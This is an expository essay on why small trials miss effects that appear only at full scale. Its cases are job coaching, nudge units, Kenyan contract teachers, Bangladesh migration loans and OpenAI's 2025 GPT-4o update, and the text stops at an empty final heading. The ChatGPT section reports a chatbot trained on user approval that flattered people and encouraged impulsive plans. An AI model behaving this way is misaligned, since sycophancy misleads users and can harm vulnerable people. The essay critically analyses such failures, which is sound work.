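# Consequences that appear only at full deployment scale and escape small trials

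## What a small trial measures and what it leaves out

A scale effect is a gap between what a small trial finds and what happens once everybody uses the thing tested. Governments try out job schemes in a few towns, drug companies give a new medicine to a few hundred volunteers, and software firms show a redesigned page to one visitor in a hundred. They then use the results to decide about general use. This is often safe, but it fails when the effect depends partly on other people, such as those competing for the same jobs or passing on infections.

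A toy example shows how a gain measured in a small trial can disappear at full scale. Suppose a town has 100 vacancies and 1,000 job seekers, and each person's chance of a job is proportional to a weight. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, so everyone has a 10% chance. An agency then offers interview coaching that doubles a person's weight, and ten people take it. The weights now add up to 990 + 20 = 1,010, so each uncoached person has a chance of 100/1,010, or about 9.9%, and each coached person has twice that, about 19.8%. If the agency then coaches all 1,000 people, everyone has a weight of 2, the weights add up to 2,000, and everyone's chance is 10% again.

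The agency ran its trial correctly. Its ten clients could expect about two jobs between them instead of one. The extra job came from the other 990, who each became about a tenth of a percentage point less likely to get a job, a change far too small for a survey of a few hundred people to detect.

### Users, non-users and the adoption share

The usual tool for questions like the agency's is the randomised controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign a sample of people either to get the thing being tested (the treatment group) or to go without it (the control group). Because the assignment is random, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so the difference in their outcomes estimates the effect. Technology companies run the same kind of trial on their users and call it an A/B test.

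Extending the result from the sample to everyone also requires assuming that treating one person does not affect another's outcome (Wager and Xu, *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, 2019). *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (2017) traces this no-interference assumption to Cox in 1958, though most researchers today use Rubin's 1980 version. Rubin's version also assumes that the treatment comes in only one form, so that "coaching" means the same thing for everyone who gets it (*A First Course in Causal Inference*, 2023).

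When people affect one another, an outcome needs two labels. Let Y(d, s) be a person's outcome, where d is 1 for a user and 0 for a non-user, and s is the adoption share, the fraction of the population that uses the thing. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) uses the same notation with different letters. This notation makes the simplifying assumption that, on average, outcomes depend on the share of users but not on which people they are. With E[ ] for the average over the population, we can define two quantities.

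- The trial effect is E[Y(1, s)] − E[Y(0, s)] at small s: users against non-users while there are few users.
- The full-scale effect is E[Y(1, 1)] − E[Y(0, 0)]: a world where everyone uses the thing against a world where nobody does.

If there is no interference, a unit's outcome does not depend on the share of units treated. E[Y(1, s)] then equals E[Y(1, 1)], and E[Y(0, s)] equals E[Y(0, 0)], so the effect measured in the trial equals the effect of full deployment. This equality is what justifies applying a small trial's result everywhere.

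In the coaching town, the second label matters a lot. A coached person's chance is 0.2/(1 + s), and anyone else's is 0.1/(1 + s).

| Share coached (s) | Chance if coached | Chance if not | Gap (percentage points) | Average over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10.0% | – | 10% |
| 0.01 | 19.8% | 9.9% | 9.9 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 13.3% | 6.7% | 6.7 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 10.5% | 5.3% | 5.3 | 10% |
| 1 | 10.0% | – | – | 10% |

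The trial effect is 9.9 percentage points and the full-scale effect is zero. Making the trial bigger does not fix this. An agency that coached 900 of the 1,000 and compared them with the remaining 100 would still find a gain of 5.3 points, even though the scheme adds no jobs to the town. The right comparison is between the averages in the last column at different values of s, but a trial with one treatment group and one control group has only one value of s.

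The full-scale effect is 9.9 points smaller than the trial effect. Users' outcomes fall by 9.8 points as s rises to 1, and the other 0.1 points come from the difference between the trial's non-users and people in a world with no users. The control group was therefore a nearly perfect stand-in for such a world. Almost all of the error comes from how coached people fare when everyone else has coaching too, which nobody in the trial experienced.

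In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the games platform Roblox, split the gap in much the same way for software that recommends games and videos. Their examples run in the opposite direction from the coaching town. A/B tests of a new thumbnail format found no significant effect in two successive phases, but analysts found a gain after each launch. Zheng and Zhao suggest that creators redrew their thumbnails to suit the format after its release, and that content favoured by the new layout then gathered more exposure and engagement. The evidence is thin, because they don't give the sizes of the gains and offer these explanations only as plausible ones, but it does show that a small trial can miss a benefit as well as a harm.

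Vaccination is the best-known example of this. Vaccinated people are less likely to infect their neighbours, so unvaccinated people benefit as coverage rises. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* treats this as normal for infectious diseases and separates a vaccine's direct effect from its indirect, total and overall effects. When coverage is high, a comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated people in one town could show almost no difference, because the vaccine has worked so well that neither group is exposed to the disease.

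### Three reasons a trial misleads

Not every disappointment at scale comes from interference, and the coaching agency could have gone wrong in two other ways.

The trial may have misjudged an effect that was already present. The agency put its best coaches on the pilot, and the ones it hires later raise a client's weight only to 1.5. In a new trial of ten people with these coaches, the gain would be about 5 points instead of 9.9. This violates the other half of Rubin's assumption, because the coaching now comes in two versions. Unrepresentative volunteers or luck could also inflate a pilot's result. VoxDev's *ideas getting bigger and better* uses the economist John List's term "voltage drop" for benefits that shrink like this as a programme grows. A pilot with ordinary staff and clients would have found the smaller gain.

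A small trial can also miss an effect because it is too rare or because nobody measured it. Suppose one client in 10,000 gets advice so bad that they lose a job they already had. A trial with 1,000 clients has about a 90% chance of containing no such case, while a national scheme with a million clients would produce about a hundred. A common effect can also go unrecorded. If the agency notes who found work but never asks who was still in it a year later, it will not learn that coached people took jobs that didn't suit them. The remedy is a larger or longer trial that records more outcomes.

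In the case shown in the table, the effect depends on s and did not yet exist while the trial ran. Repeating the ten-person trial ten thousand times would only estimate the 9.9 points more precisely. Finding the zero requires raising s or using a model to work out what would happen if it rose.

One way to raise s without committing the whole country is to coach everybody in some towns and nobody in others, or to vary the share coached from town to town, which is called a saturation design. This works only if the towns are separate labour markets, so it can't be used where everyone shares one market. It also reduces the effective sample size. Wager and Xu give the example of a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries, which has an effective sample of at most 100 if it randomises by country.

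### Partial and general equilibrium

What economists call a partial-equilibrium analysis estimates how a change affects the people it reaches if prices and wages stay fixed. A general-equilibrium analysis also includes how prices and wages shift as people change their behavior, and how people then respond, until prices and wages settle. A small trial gives a partial-equilibrium estimate, even if its designers want a general-equilibrium one, because it has too few participants to move a market.

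The standard reference on how much this matters is *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, a 1998 study of US college tuition by the economists Heckman, Lochner and Taber. They simulated a $500 increase in the tuition subsidy, funded by a tax, in a model of the economy matched to US data from the mid-1980s. College attendance rose by 5.3% with wages held fixed, but by only 0.46% when wages could adjust. More graduates mean a smaller pay advantage for graduates, and young people who foresee this have less reason to enrol.

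Wager and Xu put the same argument in symbols. Let V(a, c) be the net value of going to college when graduates earn a wage premium a and attendance costs c. A small trial of a subsidy p measures V(a, c − p) − V(a, c), with the same a in both terms. A national subsidy lowers a as well as c, so its gain is smaller than the one the trial measures.

These figures come from a simulation, so they depend on how the simulated people form expectations. When Heckman and colleagues made them short-sighted, unable to foresee the fall in graduate pay, enrolment in the first years was much closer to the large partial-equilibrium figure. If real students are similarly short-sighted, watching the early years of a programme may not reveal such effects.

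The study also finds that a national programme leaves no unaffected control group. With a much larger subsidy of $5,000, people who never go to college pay more tax, but their wages rise because workers without degrees become scarcer. People who would have gone to college anyway receive the subsidy and lose some of their pay advantage. If either group were used as a baseline, its change from before to after the policy would include the policy's own effects.

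A large enough trial can also affect its own control group. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) argues that once a trial shifts supply or demand, and prices affect the outcome, the average effect it measures no longer corresponds to any useful measure of the policy's impact. Road tolls, one of Wager and Xu's examples, cause the same problem through congestion instead of price. If a trial charges some drivers more, they stay at home, the roads clear a little, and the drivers who pay the old toll drive more. The difference between the groups then overstates how much the higher toll would reduce driving if everyone paid it.

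An effect can also be larger at full scale than in a trial. Wager and Xu note that this could happen with the effect of renewable power subsidies on renewable output, if the subsidies drive out other producers and new renewable firms replace them.

### Why the question is sharp for AI

None of this is special to AI, but AI makes people more dependent on trials. A trial is a supplement when people can check an answer directly, by reading a proof or rerunning the numbers, but they can't do that for a growing share of what AI systems do. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems whose tasks are too complex for people to understand and verify directly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing the outputs of AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions on their own, does not reliably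 catch errors. It also argues that testers cannot list every possible failure in advance because agents are meant to be flexible.

The remaining option is to try the thing and look at the consequences, as doctors have done. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and still use lithium that way, because trials showed that these treatments worked. They would allow the same for a treatment found by AI, provided that scientists label it as verified but not yet understood and give priority to explaining it. They also warn that people who deploy what nobody understands give up some of their ability to anticipate and correct the consequences.

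The no-interference assumption roughly holds for lithium, since one patient's pills hardly change another patient's illness. It is much less likely to hold for an AI system that writes job applications, sets prices or trades shares, because its users compete with one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that risks may arise unpredictably from interactions as AI systems spread across networks of users, institutions and other AI systems.

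Field evidence on this is still sparse. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports sales gains from experiments on one large online retail platform, but notes that the effects may differ once competing platforms deploy similar tools. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found that the effects of generative AI in labour force surveys and administrative data were modest compared with those in experiments. The review attributes this gap, which resembles a scale effect, to slow and uneven adoption, with firms yet to reorganise around the technology. If that is right, s was still too low for general-equilibrium effects to be visible in either direction.

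People may also judge a system before its consequences appear. *RLHS* (2025) discusses chatbots that advise shoppers, which developers train on how satisfied users are at the end of the conversation. A shopper can be delighted with the advice but disappointed by the purchase, so this feedback may reward a chatbot for raising false hopes. The paper proposes simulating what happens after the purchase and collecting the rating then. This should help measure delayed consequences, but it does little to capture effects that depend on how many shoppers take the same advice, because it simulates only one shopper's purchase.

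*The spectrum* (2022), from the research organisation Ought, argues for supervising an AI system's process, meaning the steps by which it reaches an answer, rather than its outcomes where possible. It argues that outcomes are unavailable for long-horizon tasks, such as forecasting a vaccine's effects decades ahead, and that a system can game an outcome measure. Both are good reasons, but sound steps in each separate case don't settle the question at full scale either. Even if every coach in the town gave every client excellent advice, the town would still have 100 jobs.

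Anyone who knows that the number of vacancies in the town is fixed can work out, without coaching anyone, that coaching everyone gains nothing. Heckman and colleagues did a far more elaborate calculation of this kind for college tuition. This kind of calculation requires knowing why the policy works. When an AI system recommends a policy and nobody can explain the recommendation, nobody can do the calculation, and the 9.9 points from the trial are the only evidence.

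## Nudges and contract teachers: programmes whose effects shrank at scale

A nudge is a change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reminder letter, a simpler form or a note saying that most neighbours have already paid. It forbids nothing and leaves the cost of each option more or less the same. Academics have tested nudges in hundreds of papers, and more than 200 government teams worldwide now use such behavioural research.

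The people in a nudge trial barely affect one another. If a city reminds one driver to pay a parking fine, almost nothing changes for other drivers. So when nudges have smaller effects in government programmes than in academic journals, the reason is probably how researchers measured them or how officials carried them out.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, measured how much less nudges achieve in government than in published academic trials. Their government data came from two American "nudge units": the Office of Evaluation Sciences, which serves federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which worked mostly with cities. Both units had kept a report on every trial they ran, including those that found no effect, and they shared all 165. DellaVigna and Linos kept the 126 randomised controlled trials (RCTs) that had a clear control group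 and a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone got vaccinated. These covered 241 nudges and more than 23 million people. Applying the same filters to two published reviews of the academic literature gave them 26 trials for comparison, covering 74 nudges and about 505,000 people.

In the journal trials, nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, from 26.0% in the control groups. In the government trials, they raised it by an average of 1.4 points, from 17.3%. A government that used the journal average to forecast the effect of its own letters and emails would greatly overestimate it. The gap doesn't show that any single nudge weakened as it spread, because the two sets of trials tested different nudges.

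### How selective publication inflates an average

The journal trials had a median of 484 people in each treatment group, compared with 10,006 in the government trials. The minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a trial has an 80% chance of distinguishing from zero, was 6.3 percentage points for the median journal nudge and 0.8 for the median government one. Small trials give noisier results, but this noise does not bias the average effect if every result is published.

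Suppose 100 research teams each test a nudge that really raises take-up by 2 points, in trials about as precise as the median journal trial. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is then about 2.25 points. The 100 estimates average about 2. By convention, a result is statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means an estimate above 4.4. About 14 teams get an estimate that high by luck, and those estimates average 5.6.

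If only those 14 teams publish, a reader who averages the published results will conclude that the nudge's effect is 5.6 points, nearly three times its true size, even though every team measured honestly. If one in ten of the other teams also publishes, that adds about nine estimates averaging 1.4 points, and the published average falls to about 4.0. If all 100 teams instead ran trials as large as the median government one, the standard error would shrink to about 0.3 points, nearly every team would get a significant result, and the published average would be 2 points.

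DellaVigna and Linos estimate the one-in-ten rate for real nudge trials without a significant result. In nine of the 26 journal papers, the strongest result passed the significance threshold by up to one standard error, while it fell short by the same margin in only two. Editors may not be responsible for all of this, because the estimate also covers disappointing trials that researchers never write up.

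Correcting for selective publication lowers the journal average from 8.7 to 3.9 percentage points, which accounts for about 70% of the gap between the journals and the nudge units. That share is uncertain because it is based on only 26 papers, and one estimate of it, 66%, has a standard error of 26 percentage points. In an earlier draft, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) thought publication bias could explain the whole gap.

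They also ran the exercise in reverse, simulating what the government units' nudges would have looked like under journal conditions.

| Conditions for the government nudges | Average effect a reader would see (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large trials, all results reported (as happened) | 1.40 |
| Small trials, all results reported | 1.39 |
| Large trials, selective publication | 2.43 |
| Small trials, selective publication | 3.35 |

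Selective publication inflates the average effect even when trials are large, because many government nudges have effects so small (the median is half a percentage point) that trials with 10,000 people per group often can't detect them. Small samples alone don't change the average.

Most of the remaining gap comes from the kind of nudge used. In the journals, 28% of nudges involved meeting people in person, compared with under 1% of the government nudges, which were mostly letters, postcards and emails. In-person nudges had some of the largest effects. This part of the drop is real, and DellaVigna and Linos think it may come with scale. Involving academics made no difference, as government trials with university staff found an average effect of about 1 point.

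They also asked 66 academics and 28 nudge practitioners to guess the results. The median academic guessed 7.0 points for the journal trials, which was close, and 4.0 for the government trials, nearly three times the true figure. The median practitioner guessed 1.95 for the government trials. The respondents were recruited through email lists and Twitter, so they may not be typical. The academics seem to have known their own literature well and expected weaker results from the government trials, but they badly underestimated how much weaker.

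An average gain of 1.4 points is still good value when the nudge costs little more than rewording a letter the government was going to send anyway. The danger is that a government will choose a nudge over a more expensive policy because trials published in journals showed gains six times as large.

### The same contract from two employers

*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) makes a cleaner comparison, because two organisations ran the same programme at the same time. Kenya's state primary schools were short of about 61,000 teachers, and a hiring freeze kept the Ministry of Education from recruiting more civil servants. The alternative was contract teachers, who work on fixed terms for much less than civil service pay. A school can replace one who performs badly, which should make them try harder. Earlier trials in Kenya and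 India had found that contract teachers raised test scores. In 2009 the government announced a national contract teacher scheme, and the researchers built a trial into its pilot phase.

The trial covered 192 schools with large classes in all eight provinces. A lottery gave 64 schools a contract teacher managed by the ministry and 64 a contract teacher managed by World Vision Kenya, the local affiliate of an international non-governmental organisation (NGO). The other 64 got no contract teacher. The two employers offered identical contracts, which ran from June 2010 to October 2011. Further lotteries varied the pay ($67 or $121 a month, against about $261 for a civil service teacher), who did the hiring, and whether the school's management committee got training in overseeing the teacher.

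In the NGO's schools, English and maths scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations compared with schools that had no contract teacher, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the range to about the 57th percentile. In the ministry's schools the gain was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

These figures are adjusted for starting scores, which happened to be somewhat higher in the ministry's schools than in the NGO's. Without the adjustment, the gains are 0.12 and 0.15, which are hardly different. Bold and colleagues checked the lottery and the tests, found no worrying faults, and concluded that the imbalance arose by chance, which is a good reason to adjust for it. Even with the adjustment, the gap of 0.16 has a standard error of about 0.095, so it remains somewhat uncertain.

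The quality of the recruits explains little of the gap. The ministry's teachers had slightly more education, and none of the recorded teacher characteristics was associated with better or worse results. But the ministry was a worse employer. It paid salaries an average of three months late, compared with two for the NGO, and each extra month of delay was associated with a drop in scores of about a third of the gap. Fewer of its schools received a monitoring visit (85%, compared with 96% for the NGO). Its teachers were also absent more often, but that difference could be due to chance.

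Politics also seems to have played a part. In October 2010, four months into the trial, political pressure led the ministry to hire 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union sued, organised a strike and demanded permanent jobs for them, and in September 2011 the government gave in. Although the deal did not cover the teachers in the trial, 38% of those employed by the ministry said that the union represented their interests, against 15% of those employed by the NGO. A fixed-term contract does little to motivate teachers who expect a permanent job anyway.

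Test scores rose by 0.25 to 0.3 standard deviations less where a ministry teacher had contact with the union or worked alongside one of the 18,000 contract teachers. The NGO's schools showed no such pattern. Bold and colleagues estimate that the political backlash accounts for about half of the gap between the ministry's results and the NGO's. This estimate has the weakest support in the study, because contact with the union was not randomly assigned and the researchers interviewed only 111 teachers. The backlash is also the only part of the gap that they attribute to scale itself. Late pay and weak supervision would have hurt a ministry programme of any size, but a union is unlikely to call a national strike over 64 teachers.

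J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary from a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports that some versions worked under the ministry. With higher pay, committee training and central hiring, the gain was 0.53 standard deviations. J-PAL concludes that the government needed more central control than the NGO did. That may be right, but only four of the 192 schools had this combination under the ministry, and Bold and colleagues warn against strong conclusions. The government dropped the committee training from the national scheme, and the trial version most like that scheme had the worst result of the eight the ministry tried.

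### Why programmes lose effect

Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019), in *The Science of Using Science*, give a general account of why results fail to carry over to larger programmes. One reason is false positives. Suppose one new idea in ten works, a trial detects a working idea 80% of the time, and a useless idea passes by luck 5% of the time. Of 1,000 ideas, 80 working ones and 45 useless ones pass, so an idea that passes has a 64% chance of working. If independent teams then repeat all 125 successful trials, 64 working ideas and about two useless ones pass again, and the chance rises to 97%. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest that governments wait until this chance is at least 95%, which in this example takes one replication.

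They also argue that competition between researchers makes the problem worse in the short run. Ministers see the programme with the largest measured effect, and the more teams there are, the more luck is likely to have inflated that estimate.

A pilot can also recruit people who benefit more than the wider population would. Early studies found that fortified salt reduced anaemia, but a later one found no effect, probably because the early studies had sought out adolescent women. Researchers may recruit such groups without meaning to mislead anyone. People who expect to gain a lot from a programme will join for less money, so a team on a fixed budget can afford more of them.

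Trial settings can also be unrepresentative. After the STAR class-size experiment had promising results, Tennessee gave its poorest school districts money to shrink their classes. The districts spent most of it on other things, average class size fell only from 26 to 25, and scores did not improve.

Spillovers between participants can also shrink a programme's effect at scale. In *John List's The Voltage Effect*, Collins (2023) retells how $5 Uber coupons paid for themselves in a trial but not when the company gave them out widely, because the extra demand raised fares and waiting times.

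Finally, a programme may run out of something it needs. California also cut class sizes, but statewide. Reducing classes from 30 pupils to 20 takes 50% more teachers, and a state that needs them all at once must either raise pay or accept weaker candidates. California hired more teachers who had neither experience nor full certification. In a 2009 study quoted by Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, the economists Jepsen and Rivkin found that this "dampened the benefits of smaller classes", above all in schools with many poor and minority pupils. The gains were much smaller than in the Tennessee experiment.

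Costs can fall with scale. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues also cite a school behaviour programme that became cheaper per school as states trained their own coaches.

### Migration loans in Bangladesh

In the Rangpur region of northern Bangladesh, farm work becomes scarce before the autumn harvest just as food becomes expensive, and more than half of landless rural households cut meals or portions. Many send someone to work elsewhere for a few months, but others can't afford the journey. VoxDev's *The path to scale* (2017) describes a 1,900-household trial of a loan or grant of about $9, enough for a round-trip bus ticket and a few days' food. The offer raised the share of households sending a migrant from 36% to 58%, and people in households that received the offer ate 550 to 700 more calories a day.

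Evidence Action, a charity that expands programmes with good trial results, turned this into No Lean Season, which by 2017 offered loans to more than 150,000 households a year. The local organisation that ran it had also taken part in the original trial. The researchers observed no effect in the 2017 round, according to a policy brief from the International Growth Centre (IGC, 2019). *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) reports that the loans raised migration by 25 to 40 percentage points in two earlier pilots. In 2018 they raised it by 12 points in the original districts and not at all in neighbouring ones.

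The drop isn't explained by tens of thousands of extra migrants pushing down wages or taking one another's jobs. To test for this, the researchers left some villages without loans in areas where many households were offered them. If migrants were crowding one another out, fewer people should have left those villages, but slightly more did. Changes in the population don't explain the drop either. Households were wealthier in 2017 and 2018 than in the pilots, but adjusting the pilot results to match left the predicted effect about the same.

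Mitchell and colleagues blame the loan officers' incentives. The lender judged officers by how many loans they made, and they had more households to cover and less supervision than in the pilots. In a hypothetical group of 100 households, 35 would take a loan but send a migrant even without one, 30 would send a migrant only with a loan, and 35 never would. An officer who visits 50 of them at random makes about 33 loans and creates 15 new migrants. An officer who first visits the 35 households that would send a migrant anyway, and then 15 of the others, makes about 42 loans and so is rated higher, but creates only about 7 new migrants.

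The survey evidence is consistent with this. In 2018, only just over half of the households due an offer remembered getting one, and those that did tended to have more adult men and a history of migrating. Mitchell and colleagues estimate that officers put nearly twice as much effort into households that would have migrated anyway as into those that needed the loan to migrate. But people who were planning to travel may be more likely to remember an offer of travel money, so recall is an imperfect guide to who received one. The Mitchell paper is also still marked as preliminary.

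The charity evaluator GiveWell counted two trials of migration subsidies with strong gains and two with no significant rise in migration. The 2017 trial was the first at large scale, so one of the disappointing results came from a smaller trial. The early evidence was therefore less solid than the published success suggested. Evidence Action closed the scheme in 2019. In *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program*, it cited the 2017 results and its break with the local partner over bribery allegations, which an independent investigation could not corroborate. It added that it was not claiming migration subsidies don't work.

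### Do most results lose voltage?

In *The Economics of Scaling Early Childhood Programs*, John List (2026) writes that between 50 and 90 percent of results "will lose voltage at scale", in fields from software development to medicine. The only source he cites for this is his own 2022 book, *The Voltage Effect*.

As worded, the figure counts how many results shrink, regardless of how much. A programme whose gain slips from 5.0 points to 4.9 counts the same as one that stops working. The 2019 paper by Al-Ubaydli, List and colleagues described the voltage effect more strictly, as a conjecture that effects diminish "substantially" at larger scale.

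If a programme's effect is the same at every scale, and researchers measure it once in a pilot and once after national expansion, chance alone will make the second estimate lower about half the time. We would therefore see the bottom of List's range even if scale never mattered. Governments also tend to expand the pilots with impressive results, which pushes the share higher. In the example of the 100 teams, all 14 significant estimates were above 4.4 although the nudge's true effect was 2, so a large second trial would come out lower nearly every time. Even a share of 90% could occur without any programme getting worse as it grows.

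Collins makes a related complaint about List's book. He finds its advice on scaling mostly sensible, but says it rests on experience and stories where List would normally demand an experiment. There is better evidence that larger programmes have smaller effects. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Vivalt that found this pattern across a broad range of development policies. The finding is still a correlation, and large programmes differ from small ones in many other ways.

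### Discounting for the drop

If everyone knows that effects shrink, a government can allow for it. *A Simple Rational Expectations Model of the Voltage Effect* presents a model in which voltage drops occur even though the main parties have rational expectations, meaning their forecasts are not systematically wrong. A minister who knows that programmes achieve half the effect measured in their pilots can halve each pilot estimate before deciding. The nudge practitioners who guessed 1.95 points made a similar adjustment in practice.

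In the model, asymmetric information is a key contributor to the drop. The researcher knows whether hand-picked staff ran the pilot, but the minister may not. Suppose two programmes each report a gain of 8 points, and one will deliver 8 while the other delivers nothing. A minister who can't tell them apart correctly values each at 4, the average. If a programme needs a gain of 5 to be worth its cost, the minister rejects both and loses the good one. Discounting reported gains therefore protects the budget on average, but the minister still needs to know how researchers ran each pilot to identify the good programme.

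For nudges, an average discount is a poor guide to the effect of any one programme. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that 78% of the government trials come from a group with an average effect of about a third of a percentage point, and the rest from a group averaging about 5 points.

Recent work focuses on getting better information from pilots. An ordinary trial compares option A with option B under favourable conditions. List proposes "Option C thinking", in which researchers ask from the start what else they would need to know to expand the programme, and build the constraints they would face at scale into the first trial. His example is early childhood education. Small, intensive preschool projects in the United States had benefits worth close to ten times their cost. Head Start, a national programme inspired by one of them, serves nearly a million children at more than $10 billion a year,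 and its modest cognitive gains had largely faded by third grade.

In List's model, the cost of each unit of investment can also rise as a programme grows, as it would when good teachers become scarce. The programme is then at its best size when the benefit of expanding a little further no longer covers the cost, which may happen well before it reaches everyone.

*Scaling Nudges* (2025) tries to explain weak results by examining how motivated recipients already were and whether the behaviour a nudge encourages replaces something else they would have done. A reminder does little for people who were going to act anyway. Substitution is harder to detect, because a trial that records only the encouraged behaviour will count a switch from another behaviour as a gain.

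### Which pilots would have shown the drop

For nudges, the remedy is larger trials and a record of every result. The two government units had both, and the 1.4-point average effect is known only because they opened their records to DellaVigna and Linos. A city that plans to send letters should also test letters, because a well-run trial of home visits provides little evidence about letters.

A better pilot could probably have caught the problem in Bangladesh as well. It would have needed villages from the new districts and ordinary loan officers with the same targets and caseloads as in the full scheme. A few thousand households, about as many as in the earlier pilots, would have been enough. The designers focused on checking for crowding out, a reasonable worry that turned out not to be the problem.

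In Kenya, a small trial revealed the ministry's late payments and thin supervision because the researchers assigned 64 schools to the ministry. The trial captured the union's reaction only because the government hired 18,000 teachers while the trial was still running. Had the trial finished first, the ministry's teachers could not have drawn conclusions from a national dispute, and the results would probably have overstated how well the national scheme could work.

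California's problem would have been the hardest to foresee. A few pilot schools hire from the same pool of experienced teachers as everyone else, and the pool runs low only when every district hires at once. Researchers could imitate the shortage by staffing the small classes with uncertified beginners, but they would first need to know what kind of teacher the state would be left hiring, and they couldn't learn that from a class-size trial.

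## ChatGPT: faults too rare or too little measured for a small test

The trials of nudges, contract teachers and migration loans all measured the outcome that officials wanted to change. Even a large trial can mislead if it doesn't measure the outcome that matters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, after users in a small trial liked the new version. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear is usually called sycophancy.

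### Four checks before release

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For the April update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. After training, each new model went through four kinds of check, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem OpenAI published a week after the release.

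| Check | What it examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm that a malicious user could do, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| Hands-on testing by experts ("vibe checks") | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
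| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers side by side, usage | Users seemed to like it |

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that people in the A/B test preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

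The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. A vague complaint about tone is easier to overrule than a named fault, so the difference affects how much blame the decision deserves. In either case, OpenAI put its users' approval ahead of its testers' doubts.

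The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the chatbot was calling them geniuses, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

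### Why a bigger A/B test would not have helped

Users in the A/B test got the same flattery that everyone else got a few days later. The fault didn't depend on what share of users had the update, and it was common enough for a handful of testers to notice. The A/B test results looked good because they measured approval and return visits, both of which flattery can raise. Testing ten times as many users would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much people liked the update.

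Using the same kind of feedback twice made this worse. OpenAI believes the new changes, including the thumbs signal, weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. It then judged the result partly by thumbs-up clicks in an A/B test. Counting thumbs-ups is a poor way to detect whether training has pushed a model too far towards earning them.

A direct test for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had its own research on related problems but had not made it part of the release process. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the post-mortem, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the expert testers.

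What happened next also suggests that measurement was the main problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. In March, the company's leaders had received a run of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Hundreds of millions of people used the restored version, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

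Users' approval remained a poor guide to a model's faults long afterwards. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests among its remaining users, partly because they found the newer model cold. OpenAI said that 0.1% of its users still chose GPT-4o every day, which could be about 100,000 people.

### The case for blaming scale

A reasonable counterargument is that public discussion may have revealed the flattery in a way that a test on scattered individuals couldn't. The complaints came within days of general release, and the A/B test had produced nothing like them. A user who hears that a business idea is brilliant may believe it, but thousands of users comparing notes online can see that the chatbot praises everybody's ideas.

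OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair, blamed short-term feedback and a failure to account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That problem calls for a longer trial more than a larger one. The post-mortem added that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the fault together. This is a good reason to distrust tests of single components, but OpenAI also tested the combined model before release, so those tests could have shown the combined effect.

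The testers' warning may also have been weaker than it looks in hindsight. If testers say that half of all new models feel slightly off, and most of those models turn out fine, overruling them is sensible. OpenAI hasn't published how often such warnings prove right. It concluded that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps find subtle changes in tone.

The argument from scale is strongest for severe harm, which was probably too rare to be visible in a small test, unlike the everyday flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Even if the true number is many times higher, it is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The cases also don't establish how many people would have had a crisis anyway.

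### The rule of three

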